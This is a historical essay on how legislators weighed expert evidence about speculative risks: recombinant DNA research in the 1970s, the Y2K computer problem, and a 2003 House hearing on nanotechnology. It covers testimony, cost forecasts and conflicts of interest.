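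Singer probably gave the most accurate account of what was known. She said that scientists could not describe the "conjectured hazards" precisely or state their probability. She considered it as misleading to say that disaster was certain as to say that no hazard was possible. She attributed the public disagreement among scientists to a lack of knowledge, and said the guidelines necessarily rested on judgement and consensus. Legislators could learn from her testimony that experts had no estimates of the probability of harm, which was useful to know but hard to write into a bill.

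Critics who did not get to testify could still have their views printed. The volume published by the U.S. House of Representatives contains a long statement from the Boston branch of Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists. The group disputed the promised benefits one by one. It argued, for example, that pig insulin was adequate for most diabetics, and that collecting it more efficiently from slaughtered pigs would be safer than breeding insulin-making bacteria that could live in people. The group asked for a delay, a different host organism, and a vote for every citizen.

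In September Thornton turned to ethics and tried another format. He wanted the panellists to give short opening statements, then question each other as well as answer members. The first witness, Marc Lappé of California's health department, had worked at the same ethics institute as Gaylin. He told the House Committee on Science and Technology that data could determine a policy, help to suggest one, or have no bearing on it, and that legislators should sometimes "say 'no'" to data that pointed towards policies they thought wrong. By then new data were already changing minds elsewhere in Congress.

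### Falmouth and the Gorbach letter

In June 1977 about fifty scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in most recombinant DNA work. Many were specialists in infectious disease, a field with little presence at Asilomar. Some reported that K-12 disappeared within days when people swallowed it. Others had tried and failed to make it cause disease by adding genes from *Shigella*, which causes one kind of dysentery.

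These experiments tested the feared outcome and made one popular scenario, a plague started by bacteria washed down a laboratory sink, look much less likely. They gave legislators less evidence about other dangers, such as K-12 passing its new genes to hardier strains before it died, or a worker falling ill from a bacterium that never spread further. They also provided little evidence about experiments with other hosts.

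In a letter to Fredrickson on 14 July, Sherwood Gorbach, the physician who chaired the workshop, reported unanimous agreement that researchers could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen by inserting DNA. Scientists who opposed strict legislation passed the letter around Congress that summer. A busy member could easily take it to mean that the experts now agreed the research was safe, although Gorbach's central claim concerned one strain and one kind of harm.

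Two participants, Bruce Levin and Richard Goldstein, wrote to NIH to object. They accepted that K-12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but said the meeting had not reached agreement about the transfer of genes to wild strains. Their letters got much less attention than Gorbach's. A medical journal published the full proceedings, which would have let outsiders judge the dispute, in May 1978, ten months after Gorbach's letter.

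### Cohen's unpublished experiment

Cohen had long argued that gene splicing resembled natural processes, and he tested the idea with Shing Chang, a researcher in his laboratory. They used a plasmid in which part of an antibiotic resistance gene was reversed, which disabled the gene. If a restriction enzyme inside a living bacterium cut out that part and the cell rejoined it the right way round, the gene would work and the bacterium would survive the antibiotic. Growing the bacteria in the antibiotic would reveal even very rare cases. Some survived, and their plasmids had the expected structure.

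The experiment showed that living cells could cut and join DNA as researchers did in test tubes. Cohen took this as evidence that the method was not "unnatural". Opponents of legislation went further, concluding that if nature already made such molecules, laboratory ones posed no new danger.

That conclusion is much less well supported than the result. Reversing a piece of a plasmid shows that a mechanism exists, but not how often it joins the DNA of distant species in the wild. A natural process also isn't necessarily harmless, and one that is harmless in nature may not be when laboratories do it deliberately and in bulk. The microbiologist Richard Novick reportedly said that Cohen's conditions were so artificial that they had essentially no chance of occurring in nature. Cohen doubts the quotation. He replies that he never claimed the event was common, and that geneticists often need special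 tests to detect rare events.

Cohen's paper had passed review at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August and was due out in November. In September, with bills moving in both chambers, Cohen sent copies to Fredrickson and to Horowitz. Horowitz consulted several other scientists, who found the work persuasive. Kennedy then publicly withdrew his bill, citing new evidence from Cohen's laboratory as a reason.

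Reporters asked to see the evidence, but Cohen told them to wait a couple of months for the journal, a decision he later called foolish. In the meantime, a senator had changed his position on a national law because of a paper that its critics could not yet read. Horowitz had sensibly asked for outside opinions, but nobody outside the office knew whom he had asked or whether he had approached any of the known opponents.

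Cohen was also lobbying in the House. On a day when he had declined an invitation to testify before a Senate committee, he met Rogers privately. Rogers found his arguments convincing but was puzzled that Harlyn Halvorson, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, supported the bill. Cohen suggested that Halvorson wanted a mild law to prevent a harsh one. According to Cohen, Rogers replied, "you worry about the science and let us worry about the politics."

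Rogers had a point, and the problem extended beyond one meeting. Some scientists backed legislation they thought had no scientific basis because they feared a patchwork of local bans or a worse bill. Others, including Cohen, Zinder and James Watson, refused on principle to do so. Legislators who counted expert endorsements were therefore counting political guesses along with scientific judgements, and could not easily tell them apart. Years later Rogers told Cohen that this still bothered him.

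Cohen next telephoned Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee above Rogers's subcommittee and had already talked to Zinder. After ten or fifteen minutes, Staggers said he would not let the bill go forward. Cohen was proud of this until he learned, much later, that Staggers and Rogers did not get on, and that he might only have given Staggers a reason to do what he already wanted to do. None of this appears in a hearing transcript. Cohen, whose side won, was recalling it almost twenty years later, so the details need some caution, although he does question his own influence.

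Legislators and aides often asked Cohen whether he had started a company. He told them he had not, but that he advised Cetus, whose president had testified to Thornton, and held some of its stock options. He says he avoided starting a company partly because it would have weakened him as a lobbyist. On the other side, Burke Zimmerman, the aide who handled the Rogers bill, had signed a petition for federal regulation in November 1976 while working for the Environmental Defense Fund.

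### How wide was the consensus?

The historian and critic Susan Wright has made the fullest case against this use of evidence. *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) compares how the United States and Britain regulated genetic engineering, and treats both as contests among groups with interests in the outcome. The chapter on three scientific meetings, at Bethesda in 1976, Falmouth in 1977 and Ascot in 1978, is titled "Defusing the Controversy", and a heading within it puts "new evidence" in quotation marks.

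In the transcripts and letters, Wright found agreement among the scientists that K-12 would not start an epidemic, but worries remained about laboratory workers, the spread of genes to other strains, and bacteria that might make harmful proteins in the gut. Participants at the Bethesda meeting discussed how the public feared epidemics, and how a strong argument on that point alone would make much of the controversy go away. Wright takes her title from a remark there that this was molecular politics rather than molecular biology. She argues that scientists and officials then let an answer about epidemics stand in publicly for an answer about hazards in general, just as Congress was deciding.

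Fredrickson and his allies said, more simply, that they changed their minds because the facts had changed. By late 1977 laboratories had grown enormous numbers of altered bacteria and nobody had reported harm. Foreign genes generally made bacteria less able to survive. Cohen says that when data don't agree with a hypothesis, scientists have to change the hypothesis. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, so caution then and relaxation later were both reasonable. He thinks the caution delayed the field by two or three years at most.

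These accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. The evidence did increasingly point to safety between 1975 and 1977, and later experience has supported the people who said so. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. But that record can't show what the scientists at Falmouth had agreed on, and Wright's account of their agreement seems right. Legislators were entitled to know that the agreement covered epidemics from K-12 and that some participants had other worries. They could then have decided that the remaining risks did not justify a law.

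The scientists who signed the 1974 warning provided some evidence for her view. Watson and Cohen wanted the group to announce that its original concerns had been unwarranted. One draft claimed that experts agreed virtually unanimously that a bit of foreign DNA could not make K-12 infectious or pathogenic at all, which went well beyond Gorbach's sentence about epidemics. The group gave up after several drafts. According to Cohen, they all wanted to say something but could not agree on whether the first alarm had been valid. Since this small group could not agree in private, Congress was unlikely to get a clear answer by asking what scientists thought.

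### Stevenson's hearings and the end of the bills

Senator Adlai Stevenson III held three days of hearings that November, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's 432-page *Regulation of recombinant DNA research* (1978). His witnesses on 8 November included Fredrickson, Boyer, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, William Rutter of the University of California, San Francisco, and the president's science adviser.

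Stevenson was mostly interested in the cloning of an insulin gene in Rutter's laboratory with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with another plasmid, but the university's safety committee did not hear about the incident for months. An NIH official had forgotten a telephone call from Rutter in March, so the agency learned of it when a reporter from *Science* called. Stevenson took Rutter and Boyer through the events step by step and told them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues.

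Fredrickson found this the most hostile and embarrassing hearing he had yet faced. It was also the one at which a legislator best understood the subject. Stevenson, a lawyer, was no more able than Thornton to test a forecast about new diseases, but he could establish who had used which plasmid, when they knew it lacked approval, and whom they had told. Although the breach harmed nobody, it bore directly on whether scientists could police themselves.

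Afterwards, leaders of the National Academy of Sciences nearly passed a resolution demanding a full NIH inquiry into the university. They dropped it after Fredrickson privately urged them to, because he expected Kennedy's staff to use it as grounds for a public inquisition. The Academy thus withheld a judgement that legislators would have found relevant, at the request of the official whose system was in question. But Fredrickson had concluded that NIH needed a mild law within six months, to override local rules, or would have to give up on self-regulation, so he was not simply trying to prevent legislation.

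Congress considered further bills in 1978 and passed none. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to division among members, some of whom wanted penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Wright's chapter on the same events, "Derailing Legislation", gives more weight to organised lobbying by scientists. Cohen's account of Staggers and Rogers adds a personal quarrel. All three factors probably played a part. Kennedy's withdrawal of his bill is the clearest case of evidence having an effect, though the bill also faced strong opposition.

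NIH later loosened its rules without Congress. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) describes an overflow crowd at NIH headquarters in December 1977 for a meeting on relaxing the guidelines. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare made NIH add lay people to its oversight committee. Fredrickson doubted that they would understand the science, but he changed his mind. The committee was chaired by Ray Thornton, who had by then left Congress and had heard more testimony on the subject than almost any other layman.

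### The Cambridge review board

In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. After crowded public meetings, the council obtained a moratorium on such work and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a group of lay people, to advise it. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) describes the board. The article appeared in the magazine of Science for the People, and some members of that organization had testified to the board.

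The city manager chose residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, an engineer and a homemaker. The first chairman, who was the acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board met about every two weeks for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony. Witnesses ranged from senior NIH officials and famous scientists to laboratory technicians. Members could hear a claim one week, put it to an opponent, and come back to it, which a congressman with a few minutes for questions can't do.

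Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher who sat on the board, wrote that members noticed how many of the scientists' assurances of safety lacked hard data and relied on analogy, deduction from evolutionary theory, and long extrapolation from a few findings. Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. Singer, who had decades of training, told Thornton something similar about the state of knowledge. She praised the board's report in her testimony and said it "must surely quiet doubts" about whether the public could deal with such questions.

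The board let the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH's, and the council made them law in February 1977. Park and Thacher call the conditions significantly stricter, while Time called them only slightly stricter. An outright ban on the riskier work failed by six votes to five. Park and Thacher regretted that the board considered only health and safety and not who would profit from the technology, but that narrow task probably helped the board finish.

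The board had advantages that Congress lacked. It was deciding about a few laboratories in one city, its members had no party to answer to and no bill to defend, and many eminent scientists on both sides were within walking distance. But the city manager chose the members, and a different manager might have picked people who deferred to Harvard. Several of the board's recommendations were intended to collect evidence that its witnesses had been unable to provide. It wanted laboratories to check whether altered organisms were escaping, and it asked for a national registry of people who worked with the organisms so that someone could check years later whether those workers had fallen ill.

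## The Year 2000 computer problem, 1996-2000

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a speculative risk because experts had no earlier case from which to estimate how much would break. They agreed on the fault and knew the date it would take effect, whereas scientists in the recombinant DNA debate had disagreed about whether an altered bacterium could start an epidemic at all.

In the early 1960s, computer memory cost about a dollar a byte, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 68 for 1968. A computer would read 2000 as 00 and could treat it as 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) gives the example of a program calculating the time from July 1998 to July 2005, which might return 93 years instead of 7.

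A wrong date could stop a program, produce nonsense that a clerk would notice, or corrupt records for months before anyone found out. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) describes an early test in which Chrysler turned the clocks forward at an assembly plant in 1997. The security system failed and people could not leave the building. An organisation that had fixed its own computers could still receive bad dates from another organisation's. Many owners also did not know which of their machines relied on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and factory equipment. The world had at least 25 billion of these chips.

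### Horn's report cards

Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first congressional hearing on Y2K on 16 April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service chronology *Year 2000 Problem* (Nunno, 1999). Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment the year before. After the hearing, Horn and Carolyn Maloney, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, sent 13 questions to 24 departments and agencies. Only nine had a plan, and 17 had no cost estimate.

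In the same year, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, asked the Congressional Research Service to study the problem's possible effects. In July he wrote to President Clinton to propose a special commission. Clinton did not create the commission, but in early 1998, after Horn and others had spent months asking for a national coordinator, he appointed John Koskinen to the role.

Horn, a former university professor, gave each agency a letter grade on 30 July 1996. Four got As, ten got Ds and four got Fs. If this were a college class, he told reporters, "you would say there are a lot of dum-dums," according to Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996). Horn's staff based later grades on the agencies' own quarterly reports and on follow-up work with GAO, then called the General Accounting Office. The Democratic staff took no part. The government's overall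 grade was F in June 1998, D that September and B+ on the last report card in November 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says*.

Officials objected to Horn's method. A spokesman for Koskinen's council pointed out in Nextgov's *Feds get a D for Y2K progress* (1998) that Horn was grading agencies on a forecast of their progress, while the administration reported their current status. The objection had merit, since the forecast proved too low. In autumn 1998 the House committee projected that, at the current pace, 66 per cent of the government's most important systems would be ready by March 1999. Nextgov's *Agency Y2K Grades* (1999) gives the figure reported that February as 79 per cent. But the bad grades may have helped to speed up the work, in which case the forecast was wrong partly because agencies responded to it.

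### The Senate committee and the witnesses

Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, first examined the problem in banks, because he chaired a subcommittee on financial technology. He and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, found that the subcommittee gave them too little reach into other industries, and on 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee. Bennett chaired it, with Dodd as vice-chairman. The committee could recommend laws but not send bills to the Senate for a vote. It held 35 hearings, most of them on a single industry or service.

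The printed lists for three hearings show who gave evidence:

| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| House, 24 February 1997, on federal computers | Technology chiefs of six departments; GAO |
| House, 20 March 1997, on the risks of failure | Research firms Gartner Group and Giga; a lawyer; the president of a computer industry association |
| Senate, 7 October 1998, on business | Gartner; the Small Business Administration; a small-business lobby; a Maine manufacturing adviser; the head of a cheese company; Merck's technology chief; a drug wholesalers' association; a drug distributor; a pharmacist; a nurse who spoke about her own medical condition |

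All four witnesses in March 1997 worked in fields that were getting business from Y2K. The lawyer, Vito Peraino, called it "a litigation catastrophe waiting to happen". Senator Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees took advice from the people who would spend the money. In the Y2K case, the money would go to the witnesses' industries or clients.

Other witnesses had reasons to sound calm. Nunno's chronology describes repeated hearings at which officials reported good progress and GAO replied that they might not finish in time. At a May 1998 hearing on energy, regulators and a power company stressed how much they had done, while a consultant to electric utilities said the industry was not paying enough attention. Members had to choose between insiders, who knew their own systems but wanted to look ready, and outsiders, who knew less and in some cases sold repairs. GAO had neither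 motive, so it was probably the most useful witness on federal computers, but it could say much less about private companies.

Some companies did not take part in the hearings. Senator Gordon Smith said at the October 1998 hearing that the committee had had some difficulty getting larger retailers and food processors to participate. Bennett opened the same hearing with forecasts that Gartner was releasing that day, including one that 66 per cent of companies in critical industries such as health care would probably have at least one failure in an essential system. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), the printed record, notes that Gartner's witness had not answered Bennett's written questions by the time it went to press.

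The Senate special committee wrote in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that it had designed each hearing to draw attention to part of the problem and prompt action. Bennett's committee wanted to learn about the problem and show its concern, but it also wanted to frighten executives into starting repairs. Given the fixed deadline, that aim was reasonable, but it gave the committee little reason to look hard for witnesses who thought the danger was exaggerated.

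For *Debunking Year 2000's Computer Disaster*, Los Angeles Times reporters interviewed technology chiefs at banks, utilities and other large companies, and few expected more than minor disruption. "It's going to be a dud," said David Starr of Reader's Digest, who had held similar posts at General Motors and Citicorp.

### Gartner's $600 billion

The most quoted number of the period was Gartner's estimate that repairs would cost $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains that Gartner reached this figure by assuming organisations would check and rewrite every line of code they owned. The firm estimated that there were 575 billion lines worldwide and that each would cost $1.10, which comes to about $632 billion.

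Input, a rival research firm, estimated that fixing the problem would cost $56 billion worldwide. One of its analysts said that about 80 per cent of date routines needed no change because the software never used them in calculations. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that companies would have to pay to find out which ones. He also cited a client that had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines of code and might need to fix 75 per cent of those routines. One client is weak evidence for a worldwide estimate, but Input's figure also relied on the assumption that the thousand largest corporations would bear half the cost.

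Gartner had given a range of $300 billion to $600 billion. Its analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the estimate was little more than a guess, with about a 70 per cent chance of being right. The estimate also included the cost of equipment that companies had already planned to replace. A stock analyst told the newspaper that Y2K had raised Gartner's consulting revenues by millions.

Later citations of the number left out most of this uncertainty. Nunno gives it as "up to $600 billion" in his summary of the first hearing. On page 3 of its 1998 report, the House committee wrote that Gartner had estimated the cost "would reach $600 billion". The opening pages omit the range, which appears only on page 20, in a summary of Peraino's testimony. They also omit Hall's warning to the committee, which comes just before the range, that any current estimate would turn out wrong. He compared the job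 to pricing the renovation of a house when "we've yet to ascertain the square footage".

In February 1999 the Senate committee wrote that there was no generally agreed answer on cost, then gave two figures, Gartner's $600 billion and a $1.6 trillion estimate by the consultant Capers Jones, which included more than $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. By May a trade article that drew on the Senate report, *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* (1999), was giving the cost as $600 billion to $1.6 trillion, with the top of Gartner's range as the low estimate.

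Lower estimates did reach the public record. In *The Rallying Cry of The Economist* (1997), Moynihan told the Senate that the magazine's editors thought much of the alarm was overstated, and cited a low estimate of $52 billion. He argued that Y2K was a serious problem even at that cost. Few others seem to have repeated the estimate.

The true worldwide cost is unknown. International Data Corporation later estimated it at $320 billion and a Newsweek journalist at $500 billion, so Gartner's range is fairly consistent with these estimates. The federal figures are more certain. Gartner had predicted that the federal government would spend $30 billion, while the White House budget office estimated $2.3 billion in 1997. The budget office later put actual spending at $8.34 billion, which means Gartner was too high by a factor of about 3.6 and the budget office was too low by the same factor. Horn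 came closer than either when he said the government should be ready to spend more than $10 billion.

Even an accurate repair bill would have been a poor measure of the danger, because it reflects how much code people had to check, and a fault that is expensive to find may do hardly any damage.

### Yardeni's odds of a recession

In July 1997 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, estimated a 30 per cent chance that the computer problem would cause a worldwide recession in 2000, perhaps as severe as the one in 1973-74. He raised the estimate to 40 per cent in testimony to Congress on 4 November 1997, and to 60 per cent the following March.

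Yardeni (1998) wrote in *Year 2000 Recession?* that there was "nothing scientific" about his probability of a recession and that he had no rigorous model of the world economy behind it. He used it to convey how worried he was. He relied mainly on the federal government's progress reports because he had nothing similar for business, and he assumed that most organisations were progressing about as slowly as federal agencies.

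His testimony was less independent than it looked, because he had raised his odds to 40 per cent after reading documents on the websites of federal agencies, including GAO. Legislators who heard a gloomy GAO report and then a gloomy economist might have thought they had two independent pieces of evidence, when the economist was partly interpreting GAO's work.

Congress treated Yardeni's figure differently from Gartner's. The House committee wrote in 1998 that "it has been suggested" that Y2K could cause a recession, and cited his book in a footnote without giving his 60 per cent estimate. The Senate committee cited the book the next year for faults in embedded systems. Leaving out a subjective number was defensible, but readers could not tell whether Yardeni thought a recession was a remote possibility or more likely than not. Bennett was clearer about his own uncertainty, and FindLaw's *Year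 2000 Report* quotes him in June 1998 as saying he did not know whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession.

### What companies would not disclose

Legislators lacked better forecasts partly because companies did not share their test results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, told public companies to disclose their Y2K risks, but their March 1998 filings revealed little. In off-the-record talks, Bennett's staff learned that many corporations would rather pay SEC fines than see their share prices fall. The committee published this finding without naming the companies, so the public could not tell which ones to worry about.

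Industry associations surveyed their members, but kept many of the results from the public and even from the Senate committee. The committee compared companies' self-reporting to students grading their own tests. Companies most often blamed the fear of lawsuits for their reluctance to disclose. If a firm said its product was safe and the product then failed, a customer might use the statement in court. Some lawyers thought disclosure would not add to a firm's liability, but others advised clients to answer questions vaguely or not at all.

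Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law on 19 October 1998. Bennett introduced the Senate bill, which drew on a White House proposal, and the House passed it by unanimous consent. According to the House committee, the bill protected companies from civil liability for inaccurate statements about Y2K unless the statements were knowingly false or negligent. It did not protect anyone who sold a faulty product.

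The act made it safer for companies to disclose information but did not require them to. Four months later the Senate committee still rated disclosure as poor, with few exceptions. In its final report the committee was more positive, and credited the act with easing companies' worries that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. By then many more companies were publishing their status online. The act probably helped, but it is hard to know how much, because customers were also demanding answers and the deadline was close.

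### What happened in January 2000

The Senate committee's final report lists hundreds of failures, almost all of them minor. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, a fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and seven American nuclear plants had small faults in systems unrelated to safety. The failure of a military satellite intelligence system was more serious. Nobody reported a major disruption anywhere, and there was no recession in 2000. Yardeni had put the chance of one at 60 per cent, so its absence alone doesn't refute him, but the widespread breakdowns he expected to cause it did not happen either.

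The forecast for embedded chips was the least accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001 per cent. With 25 billion chips in the world, the forecast implied at least 500 million failures, while the tests implied about 250,000. Successful repairs cannot explain the gap, because the lower estimate came from tests rather than from the lack of disruption in January 2000. Someone could have tested a random sample of chips in 1998, and it's a pity that no committee insisted on it.

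The list of failures is certainly incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to report problems they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

### Were the repairs needed?

Bennett's committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. Some of the evidence supports this, since unrepaired software did fail as the experts had said it would. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update could not open its accounts. If large banks and benefit agencies had not repaired their systems, the same faults would have affected millions of people at once.

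The main evidence that experts overstated the danger comes from countries that prepared much less. The committee wrote that, according to most analysts, Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per head than the United States, and it admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". Italy and Russia did suffer harm, but on a far smaller scale than predicted. Courts in Naples and Venice had computer failures, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and 8,900 people in Russia's far east lost heating when a boiler pump failed.

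The committee offered four explanations. Forecasters had known little about how far other countries depended on computers. Countries that started late had done more in the last two months than anyone realised, using tools and lessons from those that had started early, and some had set their clocks back. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Backup plans, such as running equipment by hand, had worked better than expected.

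All four explanations are plausible, and the United States was also much more computerised, so spending per head is a crude comparison. But they also support the other side. If a country could get through with late repairs, clocks set back and extra staff on duty, the danger of starting late was smaller than American legislators had heard, and some American work could have been cheaper. The first explanation also implies that the forecasts about other countries had little evidence behind them.

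Forecasts about small American firms can also be checked against what happened. In February 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40 per cent of the country's 14 million small businesses, or over 5.6 million firms, planned to do nothing about the problem. A few months earlier, Bennett had said that a witness would warn of 700,000 small firms closing or suffering severe damage. The final report lists one bankruptcy, that of a 38-store clothing chain, which blamed weak sales and the unexpected cost of fixing its computers. The comparison is imperfect because some firms may have changed their plans during 1999 and small businesses can often manage on paper for a while, but failures on the predicted scale would have been hard to miss.

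The forecasts for embedded chips, small firms and foreign countries were therefore much too high. The repairs to large payment and record systems were probably worth making, but it is harder to say how much of the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States was necessary, because nobody left comparable large systems unrepaired.

Horn's subcommittee held a closing hearing on 27 January 2000. Its witnesses included Koskinen, who had run the federal effort, and Harris Miller, from a computer industry trade association, who had also been on the March 1997 panel. Horn argued that the government's money was well spent because companies had spent heavily too, and their boards would not have allowed waste. But boards had read the same forecasts and feared the same lawsuits. Starr had also told the Los Angeles Times that three colleagues were using Y2K as an excuse to replace entire systems. Computerworld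 reported that the committee did not really know whether some of the money had been wasted, and probably would not investigate.

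## Nanotechnology, 1999-2006

Unlike the Y2K bug, the machines that people feared from nanotechnology had never been built, so experts disagreed about whether they could exist.

The word "nanotechnology" had two meanings, which was part of the trouble. By 2000 most researchers used it for chemistry, electronics and materials science with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. The federal government funded this work through a programme it launched in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts total funding for fiscal years 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion.

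Eric Drexler, who had popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, used it differently, to mean building objects with every atom in its planned place. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he proposed "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where a designer wanted. Enough of them could build large objects this way. One assembler would take far too long to make anything visible, so builders would need trillions. One way to get that many would be to have each machine copy itself, since forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion.

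People feared that self-copying machines might escape human control and turn everything around them into more machines, a scenario known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about such machines in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought the idea to a wider public in 2002.

### The hearing of 9 April 2003

In February 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, and Mike Honda, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to write the federal nanotechnology programme into law. Two months later the committee held a hearing on how nanotechnology might affect society. Boehlert mocked the usual five-minute limit on testimony and offered the witnesses up to seven minutes. The table draws on the hearing transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee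 on Science, 2003).

| Witness | Affiliation | Main claim about risk | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Founder of Kurzweil Technologies, a software firm | Runaway self-copying is the greatest long-term danger, but defences can keep up, as they have with computer viruses | Keep developing the technology; spend much more on defences, and 3 to 5 per cent of the budget on ethical, legal and social questions |
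| Vicki Colvin | Chemist at Rice University; director of its Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology | Nanoparticles may harm health or the environment, and hardly anyone has checked | Set a funding target, starting from 3 to 5 per cent, for research on such effects |
| Langdon Winner | Political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Some harms may be irreversible | Convene panels of ordinary citizens, chosen like juries |
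| Christine Peterson | President of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit she founded with Drexler | Deliberate abuse, including new weapons, is the most serious danger of advanced nanotechnology | Have supporters and critics of molecular machines argue their case before unbiased physicists |

The witnesses' accounts of expert opinion were hard to reconcile. Kurzweil wrote that there was now a consensus that building things with molecular assemblers was feasible. Colvin said most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-copying machines. Peterson agreed that the idea was controversial, but said that in more than 20 years of looking she had found no substantive technical argument against it. None of them cited a survey, so members could not tell whose account was most accurate.

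David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, asked why a tiny machine that copied itself would be any easier to build than a full-sized one, which engineers couldn't build. Kurzweil pointed to living cells and said such machines were several generations of technology away. Peterson, whom the acting chairman had asked to be very brief, said that molecular parts can be perfect down to the atom, unlike those of large machines. Colvin said later that a machine on that scale would have too few parts to supply its power and do everything else its designers wanted. Their answers began a technical argument, but the hearing moved on before anyone had to defend one of them.

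Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked each witness how many years it would take for nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30, while Winner hoped it would never happen. This was a simple form of elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for their judgements, and it let members compare the forecasts directly. But Sherman asked for a single number with no probability, and joked that the witnesses should choose one too large for anyone to hold them to.

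Colvin's warning was less dramatic than the others and easier to act on. She testified that the Environmental Protection Agency spent $5 million a year on nanotechnology, and had only in the past year set aside $500,000 of it to study environmental harm. She wrote that "no one knows" whether the tiny particles in sunscreen were a cause for concern. Scientists could find out by testing them. Colvin's centre was an obvious candidate for the extra money, so Senator Bartlett's complaint of 1963 applied to her too. Still, the committee's staff had noted in their briefing for the hearing that few comprehensive studies existed.

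### Who was on the panel and who was missing

The staff briefing lists the questions that the committee sent to each witness. It doesn't explain why the committee chose these four, but there are some clues. Staff had summarised Joy's article and Crichton's novel, and Kurzweil had written two books about the future of intelligent machines. Colvin ran what one member called the only National Science Foundation-funded centre studying nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment. Honda introduced Peterson, who came from Silicon Valley and had told him what motivated her work. Winner taught in Boehlert's home state. These local ties may be a coincidence, and the printed witness list doesn't show which party invited each witness.

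The panel was unusually varied, and Winner thanked the staff for that at the end. In a blog post soon afterward, Winner (2003) wrote that he had been the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology ahead of other national needs.

Drexler did not testify, although much of the discussion was about his idea. Nor did Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Colvin's university who had become Drexler's best-known scientific critic. The panel included no toxicologist, no regulator and nobody from the groups that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology. Members heard about those groups only from people who disagreed with them, including Representative Nick Smith, who accused such groups of "scare-mongering" in his prepared statement.

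### From the hearing to the Act

Boehlert and Honda's original bill already included research on societal and ethical concerns, so the presence of this research in the final law doesn't show that the hearing had any effect. Kurzweil and Colvin had recommended a funding target for this research, but the final law set no percentage. At the committee's drafting session, Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked for it to receive 5 per cent of research funds, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). The AIP, a physics organisation, reported that Boehlert preferred to make such research a more integral part of the programme. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

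Winner had more success. In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the U.S. Congress told the programme to seek public input through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, both of which Winner had named at the hearing. Congress did so even though Representative Dana Rohrabacher had objected that such panels would give a forum to "the very nuts" the scientists were trying to overcome.

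The Act also required the programme to consider societal concerns as nanotechnology developed, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman is a likely source of this clause because he had raised the subject at the hearing. Congress did not ask for a forecast of when such a system might arrive or how likely it was.

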